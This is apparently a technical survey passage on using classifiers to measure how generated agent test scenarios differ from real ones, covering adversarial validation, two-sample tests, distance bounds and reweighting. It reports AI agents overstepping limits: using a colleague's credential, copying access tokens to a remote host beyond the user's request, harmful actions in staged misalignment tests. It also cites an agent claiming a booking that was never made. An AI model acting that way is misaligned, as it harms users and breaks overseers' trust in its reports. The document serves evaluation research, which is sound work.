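# Classifier-based detection of distribution shift between generated and naturalistic agent scenarios

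## Generated and naturalistic agent scenarios, and the classifier that compares them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools to read files, run commands or send messages, and acting on the results. Developers often train agents, and test them for safety, on scenarios written by another language model. Whether the results carry over to real use depends on how those scenarios differ from the ones agents meet at work. Developers can measure the difference by training a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to tell the two kinds apart. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the two kinds are alike in every respect it can detect. Almost perfect sorting shows that they differ, but it is harder to determine whether the difference changes what an agent does.

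The following pair is invented, both halves of it. The first half imitates a safety test that a language model might write.

> The system prompt introduces the agent as DeployAssist, an autonomous engineer at Meridian Health, and lists three tools. The user writes: "Hello! Please push the branch feature/patient-export and open a pull request. The compliance audit starts in 30 minutes and our CTO is watching closely, so it is critical that this succeeds." The repository contains four tidy files. The server rejects the agent's access token. A file next to the code, sarah_chen_credentials.txt, contains a working token.

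The second half imitates what a developer might type to a coding agent on an ordinary afternoon.

> The system prompt is the coding tool's own and is several thousand words long. The user writes, "push this + open a pr. auth was being weird yesterday". The repository has 1,400 files, many of them abandoned. The agent's token expired last week. A colleague's token, which is still valid, is in an old shell script that the agent opened twenty minutes ago for another reason.

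Both halves tempt the agent to finish the push under someone else's identity. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, use this situation as one of three tests for surprising, sometimes reckless steps beyond what a user asked for. Most readers could still tell the halves apart. In the first, the user greets the agent, explains the task and applies heavy pressure, and the repository contains only what the test needs. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found much the same signs when they examined how a language model told staged coding sessions from real ones. The reasons it gave included that a transcript was "too clean", that the user behaved unrealistically, that the pressure looked artificial and that tool results contradicted one another.

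Length and tone differ too, though machine authorship is only part of the cause. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from two standard coding benchmarks. Of the real prompts, 88% contained little beyond a bare statement of the problem, and 87% were casual. Only 7% of the benchmark prompts were that bare, and 94% were formal. But people wrote those benchmark problems, as issue reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Issue reports tend to be long and formal, so a classifier could use length and tone to separate a benchmark from real use even if no text were machine-generated.

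Only some of these differences have much effect on an agent's performance. Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in several versions and ran seven models on them. Realistic requests lowered the share of tasks solved by 6.4 percentage points on average. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised success by about 8 points, while changes of style alone had small effects that varied from model to model. The study measured competence rather than safety, but its results show that a conspicuous difference, such as tone, can have little effect on what an agent achieves.

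### Scenarios, trajectories and the reasons for generating them

A scenario consists of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, the tool definitions, and the environment in which the agent acts. A trajectory is the record of an agent working through a scenario, including its messages, its tool calls and the tools' results. Engineers at Anthropic use "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms and distinguish them from the outcome. The record and the outcome can differ, for example when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation.

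A generated scenario is one that a language model wrote entirely or mostly. A naturalistic scenario is one that people wrote for their own purposes or that comes from real use of an agent. Much material falls between the two. For example, Lim and Neo cut a real coding session partway through and had a language model continue it, and Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rephrase issue reports that people had written.

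Developers generate scenarios because naturalistic ones are hard to obtain. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SynAE* that real records contain private data, such as emails and travel details, that a company may be unable to reuse, and that a product has too few records before launch for thorough testing. Real collections may also contain too few outliers, so testers add some. The shortage has eased somewhat for coding agents. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) released almost 18,000 real sessions from more than 700 public code repositories in *SWE-chat*, the first large collection of its kind. All the developers in it had opted into public logging, so they are early adopters and may not be representative of other developers.

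Safety work has the further difficulty that dangerous situations are rare. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), researchers built scenarios that closed off every ethical route to the agent's goal, and found that models then took harmful actions rather than fail. The researchers knew of no such case in real deployments at the time, so they could not have built the test from real logs. Developers have since reported some misbehaviour found by monitoring their own traffic. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's account of a model that copied access tokens to a remote host to restart a stalled job, when the user had asked only that it keep the job running. Outside researchers cannot inspect that traffic, and for many openly released models nobody does such monitoring.

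Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, recommend generation for starting work before real traffic exists and for probing known but rare failures. They warn that it cannot show how common a failure is in production, a limitation that better writing does not remove.

### When one generator writes both the training data and the test

The same pipeline can generate both tests and training data, as one does in *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for models that monitor agents for unsafe behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places automated red teaming, in which a model writes attack prompts in bulk, on the boundary between evaluation and training data, because developers can fine-tune a model on the prompts that exposed its failures.

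Suppose an agent trains on 10,000 scenarios from one generator and then passes 95% of a fresh test from the same generator. It may have learnt to leave other people's credentials alone, or it may have learnt to leave a file alone when it has a colleague's name on it and sits in a four-file repository half an hour before an audit. Either could produce a good score because the training and test scenarios share the generator's regularities, so the score may reflect little more than familiarity with the generator.

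In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic deliberately had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the company's tests for misaligned behaviour, in which the model can reach a goal by unethical means. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation cut the rate of misaligned behaviour on the tests from 22% to 15%, and transcripts with better reasoning about the assistant's values cut it to about 3%. But training on these scenarios did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. A different dataset, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, gave the same improvement on the tests with only 3 million tokens, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment. The experiment shows how misleading test results can be when the training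 set resembles the test, but because the researchers chose that resemblance, it does not show how often a shared generator causes the same problem by accident.

Studies of models that judge trajectories, as opposed to agents that act, have found mixed results on whether training on generated trajectories transfers to other benchmarks. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, built an engine that wrote a benchmark of 1,000 trajectories and a separate set of 2,000 for training. They warn that a model might exploit artifacts of generation. After fine-tuning on the 2,000, a small model correctly named the source of the risk in 32.2% of the benchmark's unsafe cases, up from 6.6%. The same model's accuracy at sorting safe from unsafe also rose from 81.0% to 87.6% on R-Judge, which Li and colleagues describe as real interaction records, so something useful did transfer. These results cannot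 show how much of the larger gain came from familiarity with the generated data, because the two tests set different tasks and the training data also taught the benchmark's own categories. Transfer failed in *DRAFT* (2026), where a judge with ordinary fine-tuning on AuraGen, a set of generated trajectories, gave nearly the same verdict on everything in a second benchmark, ASSEBench.

### Distribution shift

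Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution that a model's training or test data came from and the distribution that the data it later meets comes from. In *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) give "domain shift", "distribution shift" and "concept drift" as names for the same problem, while other writers use "concept drift" only for a particular kind of shift.

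Write x for a scenario and y for the right response to it. The joint distribution then splits into two factors,

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

and either factor can change. Three kinds of change are worth keeping apart:

- The inputs themselves change. Tan and colleagues give the case of a machine that develops a type of fault absent from the training data. For an agent, it might be a tool that appears in no generated scenario.
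- The mix changes. The same sorts of scenario occur in other proportions, as when half of a test set dangles a stray credential in front of the agent and hardly any real sessions do.
- The right response to the same input changes. At one company the whole team shares a deployment token and the agent may use it; at another, using it is a breach. If the rule appears nowhere in the scenario, x is identical in both places and y is not.

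A classifier that receives only inputs can detect the first two, because both change p(x). It cannot detect the third, which leaves p(x) unchanged, so it would score at chance even as the same action went from acceptable to harmful. Giving the classifier whole trajectories would not solve this, because they record what the agent did but not what it should have done.

This blind spot matters for generated scenarios because the generator often sets the correct answer along with the question. In the ATBench engine, a planning step fixes the intended verdict, safe or unsafe, before the trajectory exists. Li and colleagues later had people audit every label, and they found errors that no classifier of inputs could have found. The auditors changed only 5 of the 1,000 verdicts, but they also made 165 corrections to the finer labels that record where a risk came from and what harm it did.

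### The provenance classifier

A provenance classifier predicts which source an item came from. Adversarial validation trains such a classifier to distinguish training items from test items, to see whether the two sets differ. *Debugging AI With Adversarial Validation* (Husain, 2024) describes the procedure for products that use language models and lists production data among the things worth comparing. For agent scenarios, the procedure has five steps.

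1. Collect two sets, say 1,000 generated scenarios and 1,000 naturalistic ones, and put them into the same format.
2. Set aside any labels they already carry, such as pass or fail, and label each item by its source: 1 for generated, 0 for naturalistic.
3. Turn each item into features. Word counts, message lengths and the number of turns will do for a start; embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, can come later.
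4. Train a classifier on part of the mixed collection, then have it score the remaining items, which it has not met before.
5. Compute the AUC from those scores, and look at which features did the work.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that the classifier gives a random generated scenario a higher score than a random naturalistic one. If three generated scenarios score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three naturalistic ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the generated scenario scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 is chance performance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not require a cut-off.

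Husain's rule of thumb is to treat an AUC of 0.60 or more as a sign of drift, though the strength of the evidence at a given value depends on sample size, among other things. Husain also warns that a low score does not mean two sets are the same, since another model or other features might still separate them. The last step, inspecting the features that separate the sets, is often the most useful in practice. In one real case, those features were a handful of formatting tokens, which led directly to an accidental change in a prompt template.

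The method comes from data-science competitions, where entrants train a model on one file and make predictions for a second, whose answers the organisers withhold. Entrants usually check their work before submitting it by holding out part of the training file as a validation set, but this is misleading if the two files differ. Zając (2016), in *Adversarial Validation, Explained*, proposed training a classifier to tell the files apart and then validating on the training examples that most resemble the test file. *Adversarial validation, part one*, one of the worked cases on the blog FastML, uses data from a customer-satisfaction contest that the bank Santander ran on the competition site Kaggle. Three classifiers all scored within 0.0025 of 0.5, which means they could not distinguish the two files.

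Financial data from the Numerai tournament behaved differently. In FastML's *Adversarial validation, part two*, a classifier distinguished training from test examples with an AUC of 0.87. Ordinary validation favoured an elaborate model, which scored 0.536, but on the leaderboard that model scored 0.518 and a simpler one scored 0.528. With the 5,000 most test-like training examples as the validation set, the two models under comparison ranked in the same order as on the leaderboard.

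Academic work on adversarial validation came later. Pan, Pham and colleagues knew of no earlier published study when they wrote *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems* (2020). They trace the name to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and a second tries to tell them from real data. The parallel is closer for generated agent scenarios than for customer data, because the generated scenarios are imitations. In their work on marketing models at Uber, a classifier separated snapshots of user data from different dates perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Dropping 28 of the 309 features, chosen for how well they distinguished the dates, improved the marketing model's AUC on later data by a fairly modest 3.9%. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) then applied the method to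 lending.

A competitor can take an AUC near 0.5 between training and test items as a sign that validation scores will probably hold up. The same result may be uninformative for someone testing an agent, because if one generator produced both sets, the AUC should be near 0.5 however much both differ from real use. Measuring that difference requires comparing the generated items with a reference set, meaning a sample of naturalistic scenarios or trajectories.

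## What classifier accuracy measures: a statistical test and a distance

Suppose a developer trains a provenance classifier on half of a reference set and an equal number of generated scenarios, and it correctly identifies the source of 56% of the remaining items. A statistical test can rule out luck as the explanation, and a distance can express how far apart the two sources are. Both are calculated from the same accuracy, but the test can detect a tiny difference and miss a large one.

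### Accuracy as a test of whether two sources differ

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, built one from an ordinary classifier, an idea they trace to the statistician Jerome Friedman. Their test follows the steps of adversarial validation, with equal numbers of examples from each source, and then converts the held-out accuracy into a p-value. The p-value is the probability of an accuracy at least that high if the two sources had the same distribution.

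If the sources are identical, nothing the classifier has learned can help it, so its answer on each of the n held-out items is as good as a coin toss. The accuracy then has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n), and for large n its distribution is roughly normal. At the 5% level, the test rejects equality when the accuracy exceeds

1/2 + 1.645 / (2√n).

With 200 test items the threshold is 55.8%, so an accuracy of 56% is just enough to reject equality. An exact binomial test is slightly stricter: 112 correct answers out of 200 give a p-value of 0.052, so the developer would need 113. The threshold falls to 51.8% with 2,000 items, where an accuracy of 52% is enough, and to 50.6% with 20,000.

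Statistical significance is little guide to the size of the difference between two distributions. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) repeats Friedman's warning that two samples hardly ever come from exactly the same distribution, so a flexible enough classifier with enough data will always reject equality. Nobody expects a language model's scenarios to have exactly the same distribution as real ones, so a rejection mostly confirms that the developer collected enough data to detect a difference.

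A failure to reject is no easier to interpret. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a difference that exists. For a classifier whose true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation at the 5% level comes to

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the true accuracy is 56%, the test detects the difference about 21% of the time with 50 test items, 52% of the time with 200, and almost always with 2,000. More test items mean fewer training items, however, and a poorly trained classifier has a smaller ε.

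The test can work well on text when the sources differ in subject matter. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared groups of papers from a machine-learning conference at the stricter 1% significance level. With 394 test items, the test using a small neural network detected a difference between papers on Bayesian inference and papers on neuroscience in essentially all of 500 trials. When both groups consisted of Bayesian papers, it wrongly detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

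### From accuracy to total variation distance

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. Its connection with accuracy takes only a few lines to derive. Write G for the distribution of generated scenarios and R for that of real ones. A classifier that gives yes-or-no answers divides all possible scenarios into a region A, which it labels "generated", and the rest, which it labels "real". It is right about a generated scenario with probability G(A) and about a real one with probability 1 − R(A). Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is

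[G(A) + 1 − R(A)] / 2 = [1 + G(A) − R(A)] / 2.

The largest value that G(A) − R(A) can take, over all possible regions, is the total variation distance. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore

(1 + TV) / 2,

and the region that achieves it contains every scenario that is likelier under the generator than in real use. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, derive the same result for real and synthetic data in terms of error: the least possible error is 1/2 − TV/2.

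An actual classifier can only match the best one or fall short of it. If its balanced accuracy is a, then

TV ≥ 2a − 1.

Ignoring sampling error, an accuracy of 56% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.12, and 95% implies at least 0.90. Michel and Näf interpret this distance as the fraction of one distribution's probability that would have to move for it to match the other. At 95% accuracy, the developer would have to replace at least 90% of what the generator writes.

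Classifier accuracy gives no comparable upper bound on the distance. Tao and colleagues show that the estimate falls short of the true distance by exactly twice the classifier's excess error. If the best possible classifier would score 75% and the developer's scores 56%, the true distance is 0.50 and the estimate is 0.12. Tao and colleagues suggest treating synthetic data as similar to real data if no classifier yields a large lower bound. This is a reasonable working rule, subject to Husain's warning about low scores.

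The accuracy is itself an estimate, and Michel and Näf subtract a margin for sampling error. Let a₁ and a₂ be the held-out accuracies on generated and real items, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of each. With 95% confidence, for large samples, the distance is at least

a₁ + a₂ − 1 − 1.645 · √( a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂ ).

The following table applies this formula to a few cases in which the classifier is equally accurate on both sources.

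| Held-out accuracy | Test items (half from each source) | 2a − 1 | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 200 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 52% | 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 56% | 2,000 | 0.12 | 0.083 |
| 95% | 200 | 0.90 | 0.849 |

The results in the top two rows are both statistically significant under the normal approximation, but each is compatible with a distance close to zero.

AUC converts to this scale only loosely, because it takes in every cut-off where accuracy uses one. At any cut-off, the share of generated items that score above it can exceed the share of real items by at most the total variation distance. This caps the AUC at 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, and rearranging gives

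TV ≥ 1 − √( 2(1 − AUC) ).

Ignoring sampling error again, Husain's rule-of-thumb AUC of 0.60 thus corresponds to a distance of at least 0.11, and the AUC of 0.87 that FastML reported for the Numerai data corresponds to a distance of at least 0.49.

The distance also depends on how much of each item the developer compares. If a classifier can attribute a single message correctly 60% of the time, whichever source it came from, a majority vote over 100 independent messages is right about 98% of the time. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) proves bounds on how fast the distance grows for long texts assembled from independent pieces. The guaranteed growth is slower when the machine text contains more human-like material. The messages in one trajectory depend on each other, so each adds less than an independent one would, but the distance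 between whole trajectories is never smaller than the distance between their opening requests. A classifier may therefore reach 90% accuracy on trajectories and 65% on opening requests from the same generator.

### How the classifier and its features change the answer

Total variation distance allows for every conceivable rule for telling two sources apart. A real classifier can use only the rules in its own family, such as linear rules or shallow decision trees. The H-divergence restricts the distance in the same way. Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, take its definition from earlier work by Ben-David and colleagues, who used it to bound a model's error on data from a new source. For a family H of yes-or-no rules h,

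d_H(G, R) = 2 · max |G(h = 1) − R(h = 1)|,

where the maximum runs over all rules in H. If H contains every possible rule, the H-divergence is twice the total variation distance. For a smaller family it is the same or less.

Finding the best rule in a family is often too hard to compute. Researchers instead train one classifier from the family, measure its held-out error e, and report the proxy A-distance,

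2(1 − 2e),

which is about 0 for a classifier at chance and 2 for a perfect one. Ajakan and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary. Accuracies of 56% and 95% become proxy A-distances of 0.24 and 1.80. With equal numbers from each source, these are simply the bounds 2a − 1 doubled, so the proxy A-distance contains no information that the accuracy lacks.

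An artificial example shows how much the divergence between the same two sets of scenarios can depend on the family of rules. Half of the generated scenarios contain both a deadline and a stray credential, and the other half contain neither. Half of the real scenarios contain only a deadline, and the other half contain only a credential. Each feature appears in half of the scenarios from either source, so a rule that uses one feature alone scores 50%, and the H-divergence for such rules is 0. The best linear rule, for instance "generated if both are present", scores 75%, which gives a divergence of 1. A decision tree with two levels classifies every scenario correctly, which gives a divergence of 2.

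Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019) give a less contrived example of such a difference in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*. They drew two sets of 300 observations on five variables. The sets differed only in the correlation between the last two variables, which was 0.8 in one set and zero in the other. Neither variable differed on its own, but a random forest, which combines many decision trees, detected the difference with a p-value of 0.0099, and its importance scores correctly identified the two variables.

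The classifier can also detect only the differences that its input features preserve. Michel and Näf's method relies on the fact that summarising data cannot increase the total variation distance, so two sets of scenarios are at most as far apart in their word counts as in their full text. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, explain that training a neural network to remove signs of an input's origin from its internal representations reduces the distance between those representations, not the distance between the original data. A low score on a model's embeddings therefore shows only that the embeddings are hard to separate.

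A classifier test can be more useful when its input is less detailed. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried their test on images from generative adversarial networks. On raw pixels, the classifier could tell generated images from real ones almost perfectly, whether the generated images looked good or bad, because they all contained faint checkerboard patterns. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab instead passed the images through a network trained on natural photographs and tested its output, the scores varied between generators. The two researchers thought the rankings were good enough to help choose between models, though they had no objective standard to check them against.

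### Small samples, unequal samples and saturated scores

Real traces are usually scarcer than generated ones. A developer with 20 real traces might hold out 10 of them, along with 10 generated ones, so measured accuracy can change only in steps of five percentage points. Fourteen correct answers out of 20 give a p-value of 0.058 and fifteen give 0.021, so significance at the 0.05 level requires 75% accuracy. A classifier with a true accuracy of 65%, which implies a distance of at least 0.30, would score that high only about a quarter of the time.

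Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues studied this weakness in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016), using simulations with 40 observations of 23 variables, sizes typical of brain imaging. Tests that compared the two groups' averages directly detected differences more often than tests based on accuracy. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (2016), Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman had earlier found that, for normally distributed data with a shift in the mean, accuracy-based tests improve with sample size at the best possible rate but may lose a constant factor. Rosenblatt and colleagues calculated from the same formulas that this factor is at least 6.3 when half of the data goes to training, so an accuracy test needs at least 6.3 times as much data as the direct test. This figure applies to a simple shift in averages, where a statistician already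 knows what to look for. Differences between agent scenarios are seldom that simple, and a classifier's flexibility may then justify the extra data it needs.

Accuracy tests lose power partly because they discard information. Accuracy treats predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, since both are above 0.5. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) uses the probabilities themselves. Its main statistic is the average log odds that the classifier gives to items from one source, corrected for sample size. If the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones everywhere, no test is more powerful than this one in large samples. In an experiment with 100 observations per group and 100 variables, every accuracy test had less power than its probability-based counterpart.

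The formula 1/(4n) does not apply to such a statistic, nor to an AUC. A permutation test works for both:

1. Compute the statistic on the real labels.
2. Shuffle the source labels at random, so that they no longer have anything to do with the items.
3. Train and score the classifier again in exactly the same way.
4. Repeat the shuffling several hundred times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled runs whose statistic is at least as large as the original.

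The procedure keeps false alarms at the chosen level, but it cannot make an uninformative statistic useful. The clearest example is accuracy measured on the training data. With many features and few items, a flexible classifier can fit its training set perfectly, even with shuffled labels. Every run then scores 100%, and Rosenblatt and colleagues conclude that the test is useless.

Some methods make better use of the data by not setting any aside for testing. Each tree in a random forest trains on a random resample of the items, so about a third of the trees never use a given item. Hediger and colleagues score each item using only the trees that didn't train on it. Every item then helps with both training and testing, and they report a substantial gain in power. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero, 2022) avoids the split by projecting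 all the data onto a two-dimensional grid and comparing how many items from each source land in each cell. On a catalogue of astronomical objects, this test missed far fewer differences than classifiers that held out part of the sample, but it did worse than some other methods on simulated data whose sources differed in spread.

The generator can also introduce data reuse. If a developer gives it real traces as examples and it returns near-copies, comparing its output with those traces will make the generator look better than it is. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend comparing the generated items with both the real data the generator learned from and real data it never received. The two scores should be about equal.

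Generated scenarios are easy to produce, so a developer may use far more of them than real ones. Suppose a pool has 900 generated and 100 real scenarios, and one type, long sessions with a messy history, makes up 10% of the generated scenarios and 80% of the real ones. The pool then contains 90 generated and 80 real scenarios of that type, so "generated" is the better guess even for that type. A classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 labels everything "generated" and is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, although the total variation distance of 0.70 makes a balanced accuracy of 85% possible.

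Hediger and colleagues prove that when class shares are unequal, no test based on a classifier's decisions at a 0.5 cut-off is guaranteed to detect every difference, even with the ideal classifier and unlimited data. They also prove that setting the cut-off at the class's share of the pool and averaging the two classes' error rates restores the guarantee. In the example, the classifier would output "generated" only when the probability exceeds 0.9, and it would reach the full 85%.

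Severe imbalance also causes problems for a trained classifier, because the larger class dominates its training. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *From Imbalance to Evidence*, simulated samples of 100 items against as many as 19,900. At a ratio of 4 to 1, the standard test gave false alarms in 4% to 6% of runs, close to the intended 5%. At 199 to 1 it gave none in 1,000 runs, and its power to detect real differences could fall even as the larger sample grew. They propose splitting the larger training set into blocks about the size of the smaller one, training a classifier on each block, and combining the p-values. The enhanced version detected many more differences, but its false-alarm rate was slightly too high under the worst imbalance, at about 7%.

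Even with equal sample sizes, a cut-off other than 0.5 can be better at detecting some differences. Michel and Näf took two samples of 10,000 from distributions that were the same except that 1% of the second came from a separate cluster. At a cut-off of 0.5, a random forest detected no significant difference (p = 0.65). At 0.7, it flagged 75 items from the second sample and 13 from the first (p = 0.0009). A generator whose scenarios are convincing except for an absurd 1% would produce a similar pattern. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best one overstates the evidence for a difference, so Michel and Näf also provide a bound that accounts for the search.

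Near 100% accuracy, the test easily detects a difference but can no longer rank generators. If ten independent signs reveal that a scenario is generated and a developer removes five, the remaining five may still be enough for 99% accuracy. The images with checkerboard patterns showed the same problem. Lopez-Paz and Oquab propose either a deliberately limited classifier or a score based on the whole training curve. The curve would show how quickly the classifier learns to separate the sources, which may differ a good deal between two generators that both end at 99%.

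### Density ratios and reweighting

A classifier that outputs probabilities also estimates how over-represented each kind of scenario is. Let g(x) and r(x) be the probability densities of scenario x under the generator and in real use, and let the pool contain N_G generated and N_R real items. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an item x from the pool is generated is

c(x) = N_G · g(x) / [ N_G · g(x) + N_R · r(x) ].

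Rearranging gives the density ratio,

w(x) = r(x) / g(x) = (N_G / N_R) · (1 − c(x)) / c(x).

Cai and colleagues use this identity, with its correction for sample size, to build their test. It can also be used to reweight generated scenarios. If each one is weighted by w(x), the weighted average of any measurement over them estimates its average over real scenarios. Zając uses a cruder version, validating on the training examples that most resemble the test file, which gives each example a weight of either one or zero. Reweighting requires every kind of real scenario to occur sometimes among the generated ones, since no weight can make up for a missing kind.

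A generator might put 99% of its scenarios in region A, say tidy repositories with a clear request, and 1% in region B, long and messy sessions. In real use, 10% of scenarios fall in A and 90% in B. The total variation distance is 0.89, so the best balanced accuracy a classifier can reach is 94.5%. To match real use, each generated item in A needs a weight of 0.10/0.99 ≈ 0.101, and each item in B needs a weight of 0.90/0.01 = 90.

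Suppose an agent misuses a credential in 2% of scenarios in A and 20% in B. The plain average misuse rate over generated scenarios is 2.2%. The reweighted average is 18.2%, which is the correct rate for real use.

The correction comes at a price in precision. Among 10,000 generated scenarios, only about 100 fall in B, and they carry 90% of the total weight. The effective sample size measures the loss. When the measurement varies about equally across scenarios, a weighted average of n items is roughly as precise as a plain average of

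n / E[w²]

items drawn from real use, where E[w²] is the average squared weight over generated scenarios. Here it is 0.99 × 0.101² + 0.01 × 90², or about 81.01, and 10,000 items are worth about 123. The estimate of 18.2% has a standard error of between three and four percentage points. With 10,000 real scenarios it would be about 0.4.

Accuracy alone does not determine how much reweighting reduces the effective sample size. If the generator put 10% of its scenarios in A and 90% in B, while real use put 99% in A and 1% in B, the best balanced accuracy would again be 94.5%. But the largest weight would be 9.9, and 10,000 generated scenarios would have an effective sample size of about 1,020. The reduction is large when the generator rarely produces what is common in real use, and much smaller when it overproduces what is rare. If the developer can control the generator, producing more of the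 underrepresented scenarios is likely to be more efficient than reweighting the few it has generated.

Large weights also depend on very small probabilities. With equal numbers from each source, the correct value of c(x) in region B is about 0.011, which gives the weight of 90. If a classifier outputs 0.02 instead, the weight falls to 49. This error of less than one percentage point almost halves the weight of the items that matter most, but it doesn't change the classifier's accuracy.

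Weights can also remove a known difference so that the developer can test for others. If, for example, 70% of generated coding tasks are in Python but only 40% of real ones are, the developer already knows about that difference. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes a version of the accuracy test for this situation. Each real Python task counts 0.70/0.40 = 1.75 times and every other real task counts 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 times, so that the weighted share of Python tasks is the same in both sets. If the tasks are otherwise alike within each language, the expected weighted accuracy of any classifier is exactly one half. A higher score then indicates a difference that programming language does not explain. When the developer has to estimate the weights, errors in them can also shift the score, and the method sets aside a larger share of the data for estimating them.

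## Designing a fair comparison of agent scenarios

A provenance classifier uses any differences it can find between its two sets, including those the developer introduced while collecting them. If the generated scenarios ran on a newer version of the agent, or their logs store dates in another format, the classifier can score 99% without learning anything about how language models write scenarios. For a fair comparison, the developer needs to remove such differences in advance, or at least measure how much of the score they account for.

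### What the classifier reads

The developer can give the classifier the user's request, the system prompt, the list of tools, the tool results or the whole trajectory. A score on requests alone measures how well the generator imitates users, and a score on tool results measures how well it imitates a working environment. The developer can't tell from a high score on whole trajectories which part needs repair, so scoring the parts separately is useful too.

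Li and colleagues did something similar with human raters for ATBench. Three graduate students each rated 50 trajectories for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. User requests had the lowest average, 4.02, and tool definitions the highest, 4.15. Li and colleagues suspect that requests came last because generated users put all their background and constraints into one message, while real users may write shorter messages over several turns. The evidence for this ranking is thin, since one student gave the tool definitions 4.44 and another 3.90, a wider gap than any between the averages.

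A whole trajectory also contains the agent's own writing. If Claude ran one set of scenarios and GPT ran an identical set, a classifier could separate the trajectories by the agents' phrasing and habits, even though the total variation distance between the scenarios is zero. This cannot happen if the same agent runs both sets with the same settings. The agent then applies the same random process to every scenario, which cannot increase the total variation distance, so the trajectories are at most as far apart as the scenarios, including their environments.

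Running the same agent on real scenarios can be difficult because a real session records whichever agent the user chose, and the user's later messages respond to that agent's work. One way to limit the problem is to cut every transcript before the second user message, which leaves one request followed by the agent's work. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with 50 real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model tried to re-create each session from the user's first message, and a judge compared the result with the original. The judge saw each pair in both orders, in case it favoured one position.

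The agent's identity may matter less to a judge than to a trained classifier. Kissane and colleagues ran ten staged sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and ten with DeepSeek v3.2, then measured the realism win rate, which is how often a judge rates a staged transcript as more realistic than a real one. The choice of agent had no notable effect on this rate. But the judges were language models that hadn't been trained to recognize the two agents' habits, and a classifier trained on hundreds of labelled trajectories could well learn those habits.

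### Keeping near-copies on one side of the split

Generators often work from templates. Suppose 1,000 generated scenarios come from 40 templates, 25 from each. If the developer splits the scenarios at random, almost every template will appear in both the training half and the test half, and the classifier can recognise test items by their resemblance to training items. Splitting by template, with 20 templates in each half, prevents this. Real sessions need to be split by repository, since sessions from the same repository share file names, conventions and often a user.

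Large groups can also dominate a sample. Lim and Neo found that a random draw of 100 sessions from their pool would have taken about 31 from a single repository. They instead took one session from each repository in turn, up to four per repository, and got 100 sessions from 41 repositories. They also excluded the sessions they had extended from the reference set, so the judge never compared a staged session with its own source.

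Research on detecting machine-written text shows how a random split can mislead. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested detectors on a subject area absent from their training data and on different benchmarks. Performance fell in both cases, and training on several benchmarks together did not fully solve the problem. A developer can likewise hold out all the scenarios from one generator. If the classifier still works on them, it has learned something more general than the traits of a single generator.

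The classifier's earlier training can be another source of leakage. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses held-out AUC to measure the gap between two collections of text, with a small neural network as the classifier that can pick up grammar, content and style as well as word frequency. The researchers trained the network from scratch so that no earlier training data could affect the result. This precaution is sensible when the reference set is public, because a pretrained classifier's training data may have included it.

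Grouped data also contains less evidence than its size suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect, to safety benchmarks whose prompts come in families:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

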